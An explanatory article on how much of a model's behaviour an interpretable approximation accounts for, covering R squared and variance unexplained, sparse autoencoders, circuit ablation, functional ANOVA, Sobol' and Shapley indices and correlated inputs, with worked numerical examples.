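# How Much of a Model's Behavior an Interpretable Approximation Accounts For

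## What it means to explain a share of a model's behavior

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into its outputs. A large neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers, too many for anyone to follow directly, so researchers often build and study a simpler approximation that behaves in nearly the same way. The approximation might be a sum of curves, a short list of active concepts, or a small subset of the network's own parts. It rarely matches the original exactly, so researchers usually report a number for how closely it matches. For example, they might report that it explains 93 percent of the variance or keeps 80 percent of the model's score on some task.

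An explained share is the fraction of a stated quantity that an approximation reproduces on a stated set of inputs. The residual is the original model's value minus the approximation's value. Both compare the approximation with the model, not with the world. If a model predicts house prices badly, a simple formula can still explain 99 percent of its behavior by making the same errors.

### Variance, R squared and the fraction unexplained

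Most explained shares start from variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4 and 10 on four inputs, the mean is 4, the squared distances are 16, 4, 0 and 36, and the variance is 56/4 = 14.

Now suppose an approximation gives 1, 2, 4 and 9. Its residuals are −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean squared residual is 2/4 = 0.5. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the ratio of these two numbers, and R squared is whatever is left:

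$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean squared residual}}{\text{variance of the original}} = \frac{0.5}{14} \approx 0.036, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \text{FVU} \approx 0.964.$$

An R squared of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the approximation does no better than always giving the mean. R squared can also be negative. An approximation that answers 0 to all four inputs scores 1 − 120/56, or about −1.14.

Dropping the fourth input lowers R squared to 0.875, although no prediction changes. The remaining outputs, 0, 2 and 4, have a mean of 2 and a variance of 8/3, and the mean squared residual is 1/3. R squared falls because the output of 10 contributed 36 of the 56 units of squared deviation from the mean but only one of the two units of squared error. In general, if the errors stay the same size, choosing inputs on which the model's output varies more raises R squared.

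*The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE* recommends R squared for the common reason that it does not depend on units. A value of 0.8 can be interpreted whether the outcome is a depression scale from 0 to 100 or one from 0 to 10, while a raw error of 0.7 means little until you know the scale. But R squared removes the units by dividing by the spread of the outcomes, which depends on the chosen inputs as much as on the model.

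R squared also has more than one definition. *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP* defines it as the squared correlation between observations and predictions. This equals one minus FVU for a straight line fitted by least squares, but the two can differ for other approximations. The four predictions above have a squared correlation of 0.994, and adding 100 to each of them would not change it. One minus FVU penalizes such a shift, so it is the better definition when the approximation has to stand in for the model.

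### Four choices behind every share

The figure of 0.964 depends on the quantity to be explained, the inputs, the measure of error, and the baseline that counts as explaining nothing. Changing any of these changes the share, even though the predictions stay the same.

| What changes in the example | Explained share |
|---|---|
| Nothing (outputs, four inputs, squared error, mean as baseline) | 0.964 |
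| Quantity: only whether the output exceeds 5 | 1.000 |
| Inputs: the first three | 0.875 |
| Error: absolute instead of squared | 0.833 |
| Baseline: always answering 0 instead of the mean | 0.983 |

The choice of quantity probably matters most. An analyst can measure how well an approximation matches a model's outputs, internal values, loss or task score, and a good match on one does not guarantee a good match on another. Coarse quantities are easier to match, as the second row of the table shows. The baseline has a less obvious effect, since a worse baseline makes every approximation compared with it look better.

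*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds this dependence into its theory. The interpreter picks the error metric and may apply it only to particular kinds of input, so faithfulness to the model is relative to those choices. This freedom lets an explanation leave out detail that nobody needs, but it also lets a researcher pick the metric after seeing the results. Readers can't tell whether that happened if the share is reported without its four choices.

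### What there is to explain inside a language model

Much of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately.

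These components communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the residual stream: the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Since everything adds, a component can affect any later one, including components many layers on. (The "residual" in the name has nothing to do with the residual of an approximation.)

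The usual measure of a language model's performance is cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The model's loss on a text is the average loss over its predictions.

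A researcher can also compare the approximation with the original model's predictions instead of the true next token, as Li and Janson (2024) do by default in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The approximation then gets no credit for being right where the model is wrong. The model's predictions seem the better target for a question about its behavior, though many studies use the true tokens.

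### Sums of effects, sparse autoencoders and circuits

An approximation can be a sum of low-order effects. Functional ANOVA ("analysis of variance") splits any function of several inputs into such effects. With three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ the split is

$$F(a,b,c) = f_0 + f_a(a) + f_b(b) + f_c(c) + f_{ab}(a,b) + f_{ac}(a,c) + f_{bc}(b,c) + f_{abc}(a,b,c),$$

with a constant, a main effect for each input alone, an interaction for each pair, and a last term for whatever depends on all three jointly. More inputs bring more terms, including some that involve four or more inputs at once. A person can plot a main effect as a curve and a pair effect as a surface, so the readable approximation keeps those and drops everything of higher order. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, built a prediction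 method whose fitted models split exactly in this way. On 35 regression tasks the main and pair effects explained a median of 0.992 of the fitted model's variance, so for a typical task the plots show nearly all of what the model does. The same algebra works on vectors: *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) writes a language model's activations, as a function of three variables, as a constant plus three main effects, three pair effects and one three-way term.

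A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates activations instead. It is a small separate network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers into a list $\mathbf{f}$ of $m$ feature strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation:

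$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Training minimizes a loss with two parts. One common version is

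$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1,$$

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the feature strengths' sizes, pushes most of them to zero. The reason for wanting zeros, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put it, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the $K$ largest strengths. In either version the two aims conflict, since allowing fewer active features generally leaves more of the activation unexplained.

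Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study that leftover, the reconstruction error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and express its size as an FVU (for vectors, several competing formulas have that name). They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the activations up to position 200 in each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This choice of inputs was sensible, but it affects comparisons between their numbers and a share computed on all tokens.

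A circuit is an approximation made of pieces of the model itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the flow of information through the residual stream. A circuit is a sparse part of this graph that is responsible for some behavior. Researchers usually test whether the circuit is necessary, in which case removing it should spoil the behavior, and whether it is sufficient, in which case it should reproduce the behavior alone. The fraction of the task score that the circuit keeps on its own is called its faithfulness.

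Both tests require removing components, and there is no neutral way to do that. The later layers were trained with some output from every component, so a removed component's output has to be replaced with something. Researchers call this substitution ablation, and they mostly use zero, the component's mean output over some set of inputs, or its output on a different input. The different input may be random or a near copy of the original prompt. For example, a standard test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "John". The near copy has the same wording with other names.

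The choice of replacement value strongly affects how important a component appears. Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's output deletes its information about the input and may also give later layers false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, the loss increase from this constant was, for the median component, 11.1 percent of the increase from zero, 33.0 percent of that from the mean, and 17.7 percent of that from the output on a random other input. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, a circuit had to include more components to keep performing well.

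### Why a share needs a size

A full copy of a model accounts for all of its behavior, on every input and by every measure, but doesn't help a reader understand it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe a related extreme: a look-up table of the data fits the recorded cases perfectly but predicts nothing about new ones. Ordinary regression has a milder form of the same problem. Adding a predictor to a least-squares fit never lowers R squared on the data used for fitting, so anyone who selects a model by R squared alone will end up with the largest one available.

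At the other end, predicting the mean is the shortest possible explanation and has an R squared of 0. Useful explanations lie between the two ends, where a higher share generally requires a longer explanation. Accounting for a share of 0.9 with ten components is therefore a different finding from doing so with a thousand.

One way to put a number on size is to count bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and the feature strengths for every token, so over a large enough dataset the strengths make up nearly all of the cost. If $L_0$ features are active on a token, out of a dictionary of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, then the message for that token needs at most about

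$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender must name each active feature and give its strength. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376. So the SAE's message is about a quarter as long, at the price of reproducing 93 percent of the variance instead of all of it.

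They also consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one feature is active at a time. The paper gives a description length of 13,993 bits, which appears to be a mistake. Naming one entry takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the feature's strength, but the printed figure multiplies by 7 instead. The correct total is about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's description but much shorter than that of the raw activations. The dictionary is impractical because it would need more rows than anyone could store, but the per-token count doesn't include the dictionary's size.

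Bits are also an imperfect measure of human effort. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person can understand each feature separately, because a dictionary of $D$ features has on the order of $D^2$ pairs, too many for anyone to learn. Other approximations can also be larger than they appear. The tasks that Cheon and colleagues used have up to 116 inputs, and a model of 116 inputs can have 116 curves and 6,670 pair surfaces, which is a lot to read even if they explain 99 percent of the variance. In a circuit, an MLP block counts as one component although it contains thousands of neurons.

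### The total and its division

People use "explained share" to mean two different things. It can mean how much of the model's behavior the whole approximation reproduces, or how much of that total comes from each part of the approximation, such as a particular input or feature. People need the total to decide whether to rely on an explanation at all, and the breakdown to check, for example, whether a loan model depends on an applicant's age.

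The total is easier to work with because, once someone fixes the four choices, it is a single number that anyone can recompute. Unlike the total, the division depends on how we cut the approximation into parts, and the parts' shares may not add up to the total. For example, take the approximation 1, 2, 4, 9 and write it as the sum of two identical parts, each equal to half of it. Halving a set of numbers quarters its variance, so the variances of the two parts add up to only half of the approximation's variance. The other half comes from the two parts rising and falling together, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to split it between them.

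The same thing happens in milder forms with real data. In the decomposition by Cheon and colleagues, the effects add up to the model's prediction at every point, and they are uncorrelated when the inputs vary independently. In test data, inputs tend to be correlated, so the effects can be too, and their variance shares may not sum to one.

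## Splitting a function's variance among its inputs

When a function's inputs vary independently, its variance equals the sum of the variances of all its main effects and interactions. This decomposition extends the analysis of variance, which began in agriculture. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, introduces it with hypothetical yields for four potato varieties, each grown with three fertilizers.

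The twelve yields average 123.0 kg. Yields with the third fertilizer average 19.4 kg more than that, and yields of the fourth variety average 13.3 kg more. Adding both differences to the mean predicts 155.7 kg for this pair. The yield in the table is 145.0 kg, so the interaction is −10.7 kg. Doing the same for every cell splits the variance of the yields, 405.4, into 195.4 for fertilizer, 129.3 for variety and 80.7 for their interaction. The two main effects together account for 80.1 percent of the variance.

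### Averaging out the other inputs

Functional ANOVA applies this recipe to any function, with averages over the inputs' distribution in place of averages over rows and columns. Write $\mathbb{E}[F]$ for the average of $F$ over all its inputs, and $\mathbb{E}[F \mid a]$ for its average over every input except $a$, at one value of $a$. With two inputs, the steps are

$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[F], \qquad f_a(a) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid a] - f_0, \qquad f_b(b) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid b] - f_0,$$

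$$f_{ab}(a,b) = F(a,b) - f_0 - f_a(a) - f_b(b).$$

With more inputs, the effect of any group $u$ comes from averaging out everything outside the group and then subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside it, including the constant:

$$f_u = \mathbb{E}[F \mid x_u] - \sum_{v \subsetneq u} f_v.$$

As an example, take $F = 3a + b + 2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

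| $a$ | $b$ | $F$ | $f_a$ | $f_b$ | $f_{ab}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The average of $F$ is 0. When $a$ is +1, $F$ averages 3, and when $a$ is −1, it averages −3, so the main effect of $a$ is $3a$. Likewise, the main effect of $b$ is $b$. The remaining term, $2ab$, is the interaction. The variances of the three effects are 9, 1 and 4. They sum to 14, which equals the variance of $F$ computed directly as (36 + 0 + 16 + 4)/4. An additive account, which leaves out the interaction, therefore explains 10/14 of the variance, or 71.4 percent.

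### Why the variances add up

The variances add up because the effects are uncorrelated, which follows because each effect averages to zero over any one of its inputs. For example, averaging $f_{ab}$ over $b$ turns $F$ into $\mathbb{E}[F \mid a]$ and $f_b$ into zero. This leaves $\mathbb{E}[F \mid a] - f_0 - f_a(a)$, which is zero by the definition of $f_a$. The same argument extends to groups of three inputs, then four, and so on.

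Now multiply two different effects, such as $f_a$ and $f_{ab}$. At least one input, here $b$, belongs to only one of them. Averaging the product over $b$ doesn't change $f_a$ but turns $f_{ab}$ into zero, so the product averages to zero. (This step needs independence, since $b$ must have the same distribution at every value of $a$.) When we square $F - f_0$ and average, all the cross-products therefore vanish and only the squares remain:

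$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} \sigma_u^2, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f_u).$$

The argument proves more generally that an effect is uncorrelated with every function that lacks at least one of the effect's inputs. Hierarchical orthogonality is the special case in which the function's inputs are a strict subset of the effect's inputs.

Statisticians usually credit the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding, who was working on a different problem. His 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied averages of a function over every possible choice of a few observations from a sample. One example is Gini's mean difference, the average gap between two observations. Hoeffding worked out how the variance of such an average depends on the sample size. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hoeffding decomposition* describes a theorem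 that splits the average into uncorrelated parts.

The mathematician Ilya Sobol′ obtained the same decomposition for general functions in 1969. According to Owen, Hoeffding broke a function into pieces, while Sobol′ wrote it as a sum of many simple terms and then grouped the terms that involve the same inputs. Sobol′ originally called the result "decomposition into summands of different dimensions", which is more descriptive than the modern name.

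### The same formula with other inputs

Suppose now that $b$ is +1 nine times in ten, while the formula for $F$ stays the same. The mean of $b$ is then 0.8 and its variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Averaging and subtracting as before gives

$$F = 0.8 + 4.6a + (b - 0.8) + 2a(b - 0.8).$$

The variances of the three effects are 21.16, 0.36 and 1.44, so the additive share is 21.52/22.96, or 93.7 percent. The function is no simpler than before, but because $b$ rarely changes, most of the term $2ab$ now behaves like $2a$, and the decomposition counts that part as a main effect of $a$.

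The higher share also hides a bad failure on the tenth of inputs where $b$ is −1. On these inputs, $F$ is either 0 or −2, but the additive account, $4.6a + b$, gives 3.6 or −5.6 respectively. They produce nine tenths of the squared error, and R squared on them alone is −11.96. An account with a share of 93.7 percent can therefore be badly wrong on the cases someone cares about, such as a rare kind of loan applicant.

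Main effects and pair effects can account for none of a function's variance, as parity shows. Let $P = abc$, with three independent inputs that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. Flipping any one input flips the sign of $P$, so averaging over any input gives zero. The constant, the three main effects and the three pair effects are therefore all zero, and the third-order effect has all the variance.

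*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) connects functional ANOVA to the Fourier expansion. The two coincide when the inputs are binary, independent and equally likely to take either value. Each effect is then a number times a parity, and its variance is that number squared, which is why 3, 1 and 2 in the formula for $F$ became 9, 1 and 4.

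Parity looks fairly simple on unbalanced inputs. If each of the three inputs is +1 nine times in ten, the main effects of $P$ explain 60.0 percent of its variance and the pair effects explain 33.7 percent, leaving only 6.3 percent that requires all three inputs. A high additive share may therefore reflect the input distribution more than the function, and it can fall sharply if that distribution changes.

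### The best approximation of a given order

Let $h_K$ be the approximation that keeps only the effects of at most $K$ inputs. One might hope to do better by refitting the remaining curves and surfaces to make up for the missing terms, but with independent inputs this never helps. Let $h$ be any other sum of functions of at most $K$ inputs each, and write

$$F - h = (F - h_K) + (h_K - h).$$

The first bracket contains only effects of more than $K$ inputs. The second contains only functions of at most $K$ inputs, each of which must lack some input of every effect in the first bracket. The two brackets are therefore uncorrelated, and

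$$\mathbb{E}[(F-h)^2] = \sum_{|u|>K} \sigma_u^2 + \mathbb{E}[(h_K - h)^2].$$

The last term reaches its minimum, zero, when $h$ equals $h_K$, so the mean squared residual of the best approximation equals the variance of the higher-order effects. In the first example, no sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$ can explain more than 71.4 percent of the variance.

FVU therefore equals one minus the summed shares of the low-order effects, as Sobol′ (2001) proves in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*. He offers the formula as a way to test Herschel Rabitz's suggestion that low-order effects dominate in many mathematical models. An analyst needs to estimate only the low-order shares to use it. One of Sobol′'s test functions is a product of eight factors, one per input, two of which vary a lot and six only slightly. His figures imply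 that the eight main effects explain about 78 percent of the variance, and that adding the 28 pair effects raises this to about 98 percent.

That result holds only for squared error on the chosen scale. The test function is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and main effects account for all of the logarithm's variance.

The effects must also come from averaging. A common shortcut is to set the other inputs to fixed reference values, which Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, treat as a decomposition in its own right. They prove that it agrees with averaging if the inputs are independent, the reference values are the means, and each input enters the formula only to the first power, as in $F$. Otherwise the shortcut can do much worse. The Ishigami function, a standard test case, is

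$$\sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4 \sin x_1,$$

with each input uniform between −π and π. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, list its true shares as 31.4 percent for $x_1$, 44.2 percent for $x_2$ and 24.4 percent for the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$, so an additive account can explain 75.6 percent. Setting the other inputs to zero gives the curves $\sin x_1$ and $7\sin^2 x_2$, which together explain only 61.9 percent. The curve for $x_1$ is too shallow because $x_3^4$ is zero at the reference value and positive everywhere else.

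Approximating these averages numerically can take at least 10,000 evaluations of a function with five inputs, according to Limmer and colleagues. They avoid this by training a neural network so that its derivative with respect to all of its inputs, taken one after another, matches the function. The network is then an antiderivative of the function, so an exact average over a five-dimensional box requires only the network's values at the 32 corners. On the Ishigami function, their network gave variance shares of 30.5, 43.9 and 25.6 percent, each within 1.2 percentage points of the truth. On a simulated piston with seven inputs, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.039 with main effects only to 0.016 with pairs added and 0.003 with triples added. The method needs a network trained for the purpose, and the researchers found it practical only up to about ten inputs.

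### Sobol′ indices and the Shapley split

The variances belong to groups of inputs, but people often want one number per input. The main effects raise no difficulty, while an interaction belongs to several inputs at once and someone has to decide who gets credit for it. The usual measures, called Sobol′ indices, either leave interactions out or count them in full. The first-order index of an input is the variance of its main effect divided by the total variance. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

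$$S_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}, \qquad S_i^{\text{tot}} = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(F)} \sum_{u \ni i} \sigma_u^2.$$

An input's first-order index is the fraction of the function's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the value of that input alone. Its total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if we learned the values of all the other inputs.

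In the example, the first-order indices of $a$ and $b$ sum to less than one because they omit the interaction, and the total indices sum to more than one because each includes it. Song, Nelson and Staum note in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often report both kinds of index because neither deals adequately with interactions.

Owen proposed a compromise from game theory, the Shapley value. It divides a team's earnings by giving each member the average of what they add when they join, taken over all possible joining orders. Here the members are the inputs, and a group's earnings are the variance it explains. If $a$ comes first, it contributes 9 and $b$ then contributes 5. If $b$ comes first, it contributes 1 and $a$ then contributes 13. The averages are 11 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, out of 14. When the inputs are independent, this always gives the same result as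 dividing each interaction's variance equally among its inputs.

| Share of the variance of $F$ | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 64.3% | 7.1% | 71.4% |
| Shapley share | 78.6% | 21.4% | 100% |
| Total index | 92.9% | 35.7% | 128.6% |

An input's Shapley share always lies between its first-order and total Sobol′ indices. Owen finds the Shapley share a more reasonable allocation, but the Sobol′ indices are easier to compute. Dividing interaction variance equally among the inputs involved is a fairness rule rather than a finding about the function. Shapley shares also don't show how much interaction there is. The purely additive function $\sqrt{11}\,a + \sqrt{3}\,b$ has the same Shapley shares as $F$, so anyone who reports them should also report the additive share.

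The choice of index can reverse the ranking of two inputs. In the Ishigami function, $x_2$ has a larger first-order index than $x_1$ (44.2 against 31.4 percent) but a smaller total index (44.2 against 55.8 percent). Their Shapley shares are nearly equal, at 44.2 percent for $x_2$ and 43.6 percent for $x_1$. The first-order index of $x_3$ is zero, but its total index is 24.4 percent, so someone who dropped it after looking only at main effects would lose almost a quarter of the variance.

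Sobol′ considered the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and thought the real advance was a way to estimate them from the function's values alone. To get the total index of $a$, we run the function twice with the same $b$ but a freshly drawn $a$, square the difference, and average over many such pairs. Half of that average is the numerator. In the example, a fresh draw changes $a$ half the time, and $F$ then moves by 10 or by 2, depending on $b$. The mean squared difference is 26, and half of it is 13, the correct numerator. For the first-order index, we keep $a$ and redraw $b$. The average product of the two outputs, minus the square of the mean output, is the variance of the main effect of $a$, here 9. Neither procedure requires a formula for the function or a fitted approximation, so both work on a black box.

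We can ignore an input whose total index is small, but the error depends on how we ignore it. Averaging over $b$ leaves $3a$, with an FVU of 0.357, the total index of $b$. Fixing $b$ at +1 or at −1 instead gives an FVU of 0.714. In general, fixing an input at a randomly chosen value gives, on average, twice the FVU of averaging over that input, though a particular value can do better or worse.

Total indices also give a bound on the additive share that takes little computation. Their sum, which Owen calls the mean dimension, counts each effect once for every input it involves. A purely additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and if the mean dimension is $1 + \varepsilon$, interactions account for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variance. For a function equal to one divided by a weighted sum of 500 inputs, Owen estimated a mean dimension between 1.0036 and 1.0068. Even at the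 upper end, main effects would explain at least 99.3 percent of the variance, and finding this bound did not require computing any of the function's 124,750 pair effects.

### Maximum Interpretation Decomposition

An analyst who wants the curves and surfaces can skip the averaging and fit them directly. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents software for Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which chooses all effects up to a given order, usually one or two, to minimize the FVU. The paper calls this the uninterpreted variation ratio, and the software prints it with every fit. Each effect must average to zero when any strict subset of its inputs is fixed, which prevents a surface from including variation that belongs in a curve. With independent inputs, the theorem about $h_K$ implies that the exact solution is functional ANOVA cut off at the chosen order. The definition also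 covers correlated inputs, but then several solutions may tie, and the method picks the one whose effects have the smallest total squared size.

The software represents each curve by its values at a few points and each surface by its values on a grid, then finds all these values at once by least squares. The number of values grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 16 inputs requires 3,400 values at the settings used in the paper's timing tests, which are 25 points per curve and a five-by-five grid per surface.

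Asashiba and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network trained on 2,000 simulated cases with ten independent inputs, five of them irrelevant. The outcome was the sum of a sine wave in the product of two inputs, a parabola in a third, straight lines in two others, and random noise. Ten curves and 45 surfaces reproduced the network's predictions with an uninterpreted variation ratio of 0.0012 on the training cases and 0.0053 on 2,000 new cases. The researchers warn that a low ratio on the training cases may reflect overfitting, in this case to the network's predictions rather than to the noisy outcomes. The new cases therefore give the better estimate of the share of variation explained, 99.5 percent.

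The test is still favorable because the formula behind the data contains no effect of more than two inputs, so a network that had learned it well would have little higher-order variance to miss. The same software would give a ratio near one for a network trained on something closer to three-way parity.

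## Why correlated inputs have no single split

Inputs in real data tend to vary together. Larger houses have more rooms, for example, and older borrowers have longer credit histories. Several inputs can then account for the same variance, and the share assigned to each depends on the rule for dividing it.

If $f = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, then the variance of $f$ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If we learn $a$ alone, our best prediction of $b$ is $0.8a$, so our best prediction of $f$ is $1.8a$. This has a variance of 3.24, so $a$ accounts for 90 percent of the total. If we already know $b$, learning $a$ adds only the part of $a$ that $b$ doesn't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so $a$ accounts for 10 percent. Sharing the overlap equally gives each input 50 percent.

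The same three figures hold for $b$, and the sum of the two inputs explains 100 percent of the variance. For a general correlation $r$, the first two figures are $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$, so they agree only when $r$ is zero.

The averaging recipe for independent inputs also fails. It gives main effects of $1.8a$ and $1.8b$, each of which includes the overlap. Although $f$ is a plain sum with no interaction, the terms add up to $f$ only if we include an "interaction" of $-0.8(a+b)$, whose variance is 64 percent of the variance of $f$.

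### The generalized decomposition

The usual repair keeps hierarchical orthogonality and gives up the requirement that all effects be uncorrelated. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the idea to the statistician Charles Stone (1994). Giles Hooker (2007) restated it as a minimization problem and gave it the name generalized functional ANOVA. The effects $f_u$ are the functions that minimize

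$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(F - \sum_u f_u(x_u)\Big)^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[f_u(x_u)\,g(x_v)] = 0$$

for every strict subset $v$ of $u$ and every function $g$ of the inputs in $v$. The sum includes a term that depends on all the inputs, so the error can always reach zero. The constraint therefore does all the work of choosing among the possible splits.

In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) writes the constraint as a requirement that $f_u$ average to zero whenever we fix any strict subset of its inputs. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition imposes the same condition. Under it, $f_a$ and $f_b$ may be correlated. For $f = a + b$, the effects are $a$ and $b$, and the false interaction disappears.

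The product $f = ab$ gives a more surprising result. With independent inputs it is pure interaction, so main effects explain 0 percent of its variance. With correlation $r$, we can find the main effects by averaging the decomposition at a fixed value of $a$. The interaction drops out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[ab \mid a] = f_0 + f_a(a) + \mathbb{E}[f_b(b) \mid a].$$

At a fixed $a$, $b$ has mean $ra$ and variance $1 - r^2$. The left side is therefore $ra^2$, and the constant $f_0$, which is the mean of $ab$, is $r$. Since $a$ and $b$ play the same role, we can try the same curve for both, $c(x^2 - 1)$. The average of $b^2 - 1$ at a fixed $a$ is $r^2(a^2 - 1)$, so the equation becomes

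$$r(a^2 - 1) = c(a^2-1) + c\,r^2(a^2-1), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{r}{1+r^2}.$$

Each main effect is thus $\frac{r}{1+r^2}(x^2-1)$. To get the additive share, note that $a^2$ and $b^2$ each have variance 2 and that their covariance is $2r^2$. The two main effects together have variance $c^2(4 + 4r^2)$, and $ab$ has variance $1 + r^2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{4r^2}{(1+r^2)^2}.$$

| Correlation of $a$ and $b$ | Additive share of $ab$ |
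|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% |
| 0.8 | 95.2% |
| 0.9 | 98.9% |

The product of two inputs can be written as $ab = \tfrac12(a^2 + b^2) - \tfrac12(a-b)^2$. The first part is additive, and when the inputs are strongly correlated, $a - b$ is usually small. Hierarchical orthogonality assigns as much as possible to the lower-order terms, so it counts nearly all of the product as main effects.

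The additive account is still a poor description of multiplication. At a correlation of 0.8 it never falls below −0.18, although $ab$ is negative on about a fifth of inputs. It gives 3.73 for both $(a, b) = (2, 2)$ and $(a, b) = (2, −2)$, but the true values are 4 and −4. If the inputs were uncorrelated but kept their individual distributions, the same account would have an R squared of −1.59.

### The covariance terms

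Main effects of correlated inputs are usually correlated themselves, so the variance has extra terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} \operatorname{Var}(f_u) + 2\sum_{\{u,v\}} \operatorname{Cov}(f_u, f_v),$$

where the second sum runs over pairs of groups neither of which contains the other. The constraint removes all the other covariances.

| Share of variance at correlation 0.8 | $f = a + b$ | $f = ab$ |
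|---|---|---|
| Main effect of $a$ | 27.8% | 29.0% |
| Main effect of $b$ | 27.8% | 29.0% |
| Covariance of the two | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Interaction | 0% | 4.8% |

The covariance is the largest entry in both columns, and it belongs to neither input. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) proposed adding each effect's covariances with the other effects to its variance. The resulting indices always sum to one, and for $a + b$ they give each input 50 percent.

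But the indices can be negative. At the same correlation, $a - 0.5b$ has variance 0.45, the effect of $b$ has variance 0.25, and the covariance of the two effects is −0.4. The index of $b$ is therefore −33 percent and the index of $a$ is 133 percent. If we instead learn the inputs one at a time and measure how much more variance each one explains, $a$ accounts for 80 percent and $b$ for 20 percent, in either order. A negative index shows that two effects partly cancel, and it can't be read as a fraction.

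### When the effects are unique

The classical uniqueness theorem requires the inputs to fill a box, with a joint density between two positive constants everywhere. Roughly, no combination of input values in the box can be impossible or too rare. Normal inputs fail this condition because their range is unbounded.

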